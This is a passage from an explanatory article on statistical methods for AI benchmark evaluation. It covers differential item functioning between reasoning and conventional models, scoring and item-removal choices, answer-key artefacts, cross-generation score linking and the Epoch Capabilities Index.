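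Turning reasoning on raised the log-odds of average accuracy by 0.59 in the version trained on both reasoned and direct answers. The versions trained on only one kind differed by 1.75. Part of the excess may come from what the student learned from its teacher's solutions. But much of it may come from the switch not working, since the mixed version still wrote 2,971 tokens per answer with reasoning off, compared with 430 for the version trained only on direct answers. A cleaner comparison would train two students on the same questions and the same teacher's answers, with the reasoning removed from one student's copies.

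Comparing separately trained models often gives different results from comparing two settings of the same model. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) places eight model families in high, middle and low classes on a measure that compares results with and without reasoning. When the researchers replaced pairs of separately trained models with two prompts for the same model, three of the eight families changed class, not all in the same direction.

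Even a routine update can change a model's performance on many items without any reasoning. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) gave 2,000 MMLU-Pro items to Llama 3 and 3.1, and to Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 with thinking off, running each item ten times. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points for Llama and 2.8 for Qwen. Qwen's small increase combined 306 items that improved with 254 that got worse, and these items changed by a median of nine successes in ten runs.

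The Llama results are less certain. The study counted a change of two successes in ten as reliable, but an item with an unchanged success rate of 50% would show at least that much change about half the time. The paper also gives two totals for Llama's changed items, 426 and 591. Changes in the two families correlated at only .11 across the 431 items that could be compared. Llama got worse at physics and Qwen got worse at law, so there is little sign that both updates raised the same trait.

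Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, paired a conventional model with a reasoning model from each of five families, including almost the same Qwen pair. They used these models to repeat four studies of how political cues affect people's opinions. The paired models differ in generation as well as reasoning. For example, one pair is Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 4.5 Haiku. Models often gave no opinion, so only eight of the 20 possible comparisons have results for both models. The reasoning model's answers followed the human pattern more closely in three and less closely in five. These results are averages for each experimental condition, so they can't show which items shifted. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Qwen3-8B can each run with reasoning on or off, and comparing those two settings would have removed the difference in generation.

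Reasoning training can have opposite effects in different model families. In *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026), Cacioli describes 20 models that answered 452 two-choice questions and then decided whether to keep or withdraw each answer. DeepSeek V3.2 withdrew 6.7% of its correct answers, while the reasoning model R1 withdrew 94.6%. Qwen3 Next 80B, by contrast, kept 73% of its wrong answers in its Instruct version and 96% in its Thinking version. An evaluator who put both reasoning models in one focal group would average a large increase in withdrawals with an apparent decrease.

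Cacioli treats these as observations about two pairs. The DeepSeek models differ in more than reasoning training, and the Thinking version's 96% is 26 out of only 27 errors. Cacioli has also withdrawn a result from an earlier version of the paper, that R1 was more confident when it was wrong, because the software had recorded 71 declined questions as confident errors. To avoid similar errors, an on-off experiment should count declined and unfinished answers separately in each condition before calculating any gain.

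## Deciding how to score and report the added items

If these checks show that the 12 added items measure skill at web search, the evaluator still has to decide whether search should count toward the score. The loadings and the DIF are the same either way, so the decision depends on what the battery is for. If it is meant to predict how useful a model is to people who give it a search tool, search is an auxiliary dimension and belongs in the score. If it is meant to measure how many facts a model has stored, search is a nuisance dimension, because a model can look up facts it never learned.

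The evaluator should write down the purpose before seeing which models each scoring rule favours. Otherwise they can easily choose a purpose that justifies the ranking they prefer.

### Two models and 52 items

Suppose a battery has 40 old items and 12 added ones that measure planning. Model A is conventional and model B is a reasoning model. Both make many attempts at every item, so luck hardly matters. On average, A solves 30 of the old items and 5 of the added ones, and B solves 28 of the old and 9 of the added.

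| Scoring choice | Model A | Model B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score on all 52 items | 67% | 71% | B |
| One score, without one faulty added item | 69% | 71% | B |
| Old items only | 75% | 70% | A |
| Separate difficulties for each group on the added items | θ = 1.10 | θ = 0.85 | A |
| Two scores | 75% general, 42% planning | 70% general, 75% planning | A on general, B on planning |

The second row assumes that B always solved the faulty item and A never did. The fourth row uses the Rasch model with a difficulty of 0 for every old item, and assumes that each model does as well on the added items as the item difficulties for its group predict.

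One score with common parameters is defensible if planning is part of what the battery should measure and has the right weight. Here 12 of the 52 items test planning, so it gets 23% of the weight. If the evaluator had written only six planning items with the same success rates, A and B would have tied at 32.5 out of 46. With fewer than six, A would have scored higher. The ranking therefore depends on how many planning items the evaluator happened to write, unless the evaluator sets the weight deliberately. A single score is also fine when the DIF is too small to change any comparison that readers will make.

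Group-specific parameters make sense for a known fault that affects one group, such as a grader that misreads reasoning models' answer format, if nobody can regrade the answers. They are a poor choice for a real difference in planning, because they remove the average difference between the groups. B then gets credit for planning better than other reasoning models, but not for planning better than A. Two models with identical answers can also get different scores, which would give developers a reason to hide their training methods. With the difficulties in this example, a conventional model that solves 36 of the 52 items gets a θ of 1.20, and a reasoning model that solves the same 36 gets 0.76.

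A second score is the best choice when planning varies within the groups, matters for the battery's purpose and is measured by enough items. With the residual correlations of .17 from the earlier example, a score from 12 items with one attempt each has a reliability of about .71, so about 71% of its variance reflects lasting differences between models of equal general ability. With four items, the reliability is only .45. Epoch AI also sets a minimum for its separate mathematics and software engineering scores. A model must score between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in the domain, because results near 0% or 100% carry little information.

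Tests of disposition often need two scores. Suppose a battery has 100 harmful requests, and an evaluator adds 100 harmless ones that look harmful. A model that refuses everything and a model that answers everything would both get 100 out of 200. Separate scores for the two kinds of request would show the difference between the models.

Dropping an item is right when it is broken and the evaluator can't repair it. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 8.8% of the items in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, have faults such as wrong answer keys or a grader that accepts "$7" but rejects "$7.00". In the paper's comparison of 11 models, removing these items moves DeepSeek-R1 from ninth place to second and raises its accuracy from 80.9% to 94.6%.

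Removing items can't produce that jump by itself. Even if R1 had failed every removed item, its accuracy would have risen only to 80.9/91.2 = 88.7%, seventh in the revised ranking. Either someone also regraded the remaining answers or the figures are wrong. The example still supports fixing faulty items, but regrading a correct answer of "$7.00" is better than deleting the question.

The evaluator should withhold the comparison when the cause of the DIF is unknown and the ranking changes between defensible scoring rules, or when the groups' abilities don't overlap. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes a related problem where a model falls outside the range of the models that set the scale. The anchor set may then have too few items near that model's level to locate its ability. The evaluator can still publish each model's results on the old and added items without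 ranking the models.

### The case for and against removing items with DIF

Removing the added items gives a cleaner comparison. If they leaked to newer models, keeping them rewards memorization, and a reader who compares this year's scores with last year's will see progress that didn't happen. Removal also does little harm on a school test with many other items that measure the same skill.

Dropping flagged items can do much more harm to an AI battery, because those items may be the only ones that measure the new skill. If an evaluator drops every added item on which new models do better than expected from their scores on the old items, the remaining battery can't measure any new ability. Repeating this for each generation would limit the battery to the skills on which the first generation differed.

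Removing DIF items also changes the mix of skills in a test. This probably happened in Zheng and Yang's low-DIF subtests, which reversed many near ties. If the evaluator removes only the items that favour new models, the result is biased towards old models.

The case against automatically removing flagged items seems stronger the more the battery is meant to track what new models can do. A flag is a good reason to inspect an item, but the evaluator should delete it only for a fault that an expert would recognise without knowing which group benefits. If inspection doesn't settle whether the item is faulty, the evaluator can publish the ranking with and without it, and keep running it so that later data can help decide.

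### When the extra dimension comes from the answer key

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, give an example of an extra pattern that is at least partly a nuisance. They analysed 1,348 language models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Their method places each model and each item at a point on a two-dimensional map:

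log-odds of success = θ + item easiness − distance between model and item

Two models with the same θ can therefore succeed on different items, depending on where the models are on the map. Within many tasks, nearby items tended to share the same correct answer, whereas an evaluator might expect them to need the same skill. In a navigation task, the 145 items with the answer "No" formed one cluster and the 105 with the answer "Yes" formed another.

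In the raw results for a logic puzzle called Web of Lies, one model solved all 122 items whose answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 whose answer was "No". Another model did the reverse. Each appears to have given a single answer every time. A preference for one answer isn't reasoning ability, so it's a nuisance on this test.

An evaluator could easily create DIF this way. If 10 of the 12 planning items had the answer "No", models that tend to answer "No" would look like better planners.

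Luo and colleagues then estimated how much each model gained or lost from its answer preferences. A small Phi model and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 gave almost the same number of correct answers, 3,253 and 3,239. Without the estimated effect of these preferences, Phi fell from 396th place to 814th and the DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th.

These moves depend heavily on the convention used to fix each model's average answer effect. The researchers needed one because raising a model's θ by 1 and lowering all its answer effects by 1 gives the same predictions. They made each model's effects average zero over the 41 distinct correct answers. Seventeen of those answers are numbers from a single counting task with only 250 items. The DeepSeek model solved 61% of that task and Phi solved 39%, so this convention favours DeepSeek. If the researchers had made the effects average zero over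 items instead, the effects would have added up to zero for every model, and leaving them out would have changed no ranks.

Changing how the test is scored is safer than adjusting for answer preferences afterwards. In a separate experiment with up to 18 models, the answer-key pattern was stronger when the software compared the probabilities of the option letters than when it compared the full option texts' probabilities. Adjusting the letter-based results for letter preferences moved the ranking further from the text-based one, lowering the rank correlation between the two from .98 to .88 with 17 models.

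In a sample of 100 models, the map still improved predictions of held-out responses after the researchers accounted for the task and the correct answer, so the answer key doesn't explain everything on the map. Some of what remains may be real differences in skill. Luo and colleagues recommend stating the evaluation's purpose and publishing the rankings with and without the answer contribution, which is good advice for any disputed dimension.

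### Linking scores across generations

A trend line over several generations requires linking, which places scores from different item sets on one scale. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) describes the usual method, which fits each set separately and then shifts and stretches one scale until the items shared by both sets line up.

In *Growing Pains* (2026), Habba, Itzhak and colleagues instead estimate the parameters of the first dataset's items, choose a representative set of anchors and keep the anchors' parameters fixed from then on. When they add a new dataset, they estimate its items' parameters on the scale that the anchors define, then choose anchors from it too. Old models keep their scores, and nobody has to rerun them. Refitting everything together would shift the old scores every time.

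Habba and colleagues tested this on six datasets with 395 models, and on the 57 subjects of MMLU with 428 models. With 100 anchors per dataset, they predicted a model's accuracy on the full datasets to within two or three percentage points. On the six datasets, the predicted ranking had a correlation of .94 with the full ranking, compared with .91 for averaging 100 random questions. With 25 questions the advantage was larger, at .88 compared with .82. They needed about 100 reference models for reliable results on the six datasets.

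The experiment simulated the passage of time by adding existing datasets in random order, so it doesn't show what happens when the old anchors become easier for a new generation of models for some reason other than ability.

An anchor's real difficulty can change even when its parameters are held fixed. Suppose 10 of 40 anchors leak and become one logit easier for the next generation. If all the items have equal loadings, that generation's θ will be about 10/40 = 0.25 too high, and added items calibrated on those models will look 0.25 harder than they are. If these items become the anchors for the following generation and a quarter of them leak too, the error grows to 0.5, and after four such links it reaches a full logit.

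*Bayesian Consensus Calibration* notes that anchors don't have to be exactly invariant for a comparison to be valid, and that exact invariance isn't realistic. If 40 anchors drift independently, with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits and no common direction, the error in the link is only about 0.5/√40 = 0.08 logits. Drift in a common direction causes more error. If it affects a minority of the anchors, the evaluator can find it by comparing their relative difficulties across generations. Drift that affects all the anchors equally leaves their relative difficulties unchanged, so it looks like progress.

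Another way to link item sets is to have the same models answer all of them, as *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) does. A reference group of old open models can answer every added set. Their weights were fixed before anyone wrote the new items, so they can't have trained on those items. Their results show how hard the new items are for old models, provided they solve at least some of them.

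Changing the mix of skills can make a trend misleading even when the link is perfect. Suppose each generation gains 0.5 logits on the old items and 1.5 on planning items. The overall gain per generation is then 0.5 on a battery of only old items, about 0.73 if 12 of 52 items test planning, and 1.0 if half the items do. Progress seems to double because the battery contains more planning items, although neither skill is improving any faster.

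### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The same question arises for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. The formula is the two-parameter model with a whole benchmark in place of an item:

benchmark score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. The paper estimated these values from 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Few models from 2023 were scored on the same benchmarks as the latest models, but models released in between were scored on some of the older benchmarks and some of the newer ones. These overlaps allow all the models to be placed on one scale.

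The zero point and units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. It refits the whole scale as new results arrive, so a model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it. The index also has the same weighting problem as the 52-item battery. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

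Epoch AI's analysis of data from September 2026 found that the best reasoning models improved by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for the best non-reasoning models. That could be a real acceleration in general capability, but it could also come partly from a change in the tests, if newer benchmarks contain more of the mathematics, programming and multi-step problems that reasoning models are especially good at. Because the index has only one C for each model, it counts a special advantage on those benchmarks as general capability.

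The gains in mathematics and programming are real under either explanation, but it is uncertain how far they extend to other skills. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. A trend on a fixed set of benchmarks that both generations have taken would be more informative than one whose benchmarks change. The errors left after fitting one number to each model are also useful. For example, Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests the interpretation of images.

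A summer 2026 version of the index replaces the single capability with four: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic tasks, and older question-answering tests. It also includes nine levels of human performance, from an average person to a committee of experts. One scale can't represent both people and models well, because most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse.

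With four scores, whether AI has overtaken people depends on which score is used. The best models scored above every human level on the science scale, about the same as skilled generalists on agentic tasks, and still below experts on abstract puzzles. People also led on the older tests, but no frontier model had been tested on the benchmarks that best define that scale, so this lead is weak evidence about current models.

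Estimating the four scores requires stronger assumptions than estimating one. Only 6% of the pairings of test taker and benchmark have a score, and without extra assumptions, repeated runs found different sets of skills. The researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists on every skill, and that each release in a model family is probably better than the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human levels differently, and some forecasts of when AI would overtake people moved by years as a result.

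The assumption that new releases improve on earlier ones is usually right, but it affects the estimates most for skills on which a new model has few scores. An evaluator can't treat a fitted improvement on such a skill as independent evidence that the new generation has improved, because it partly reflects the assumption.
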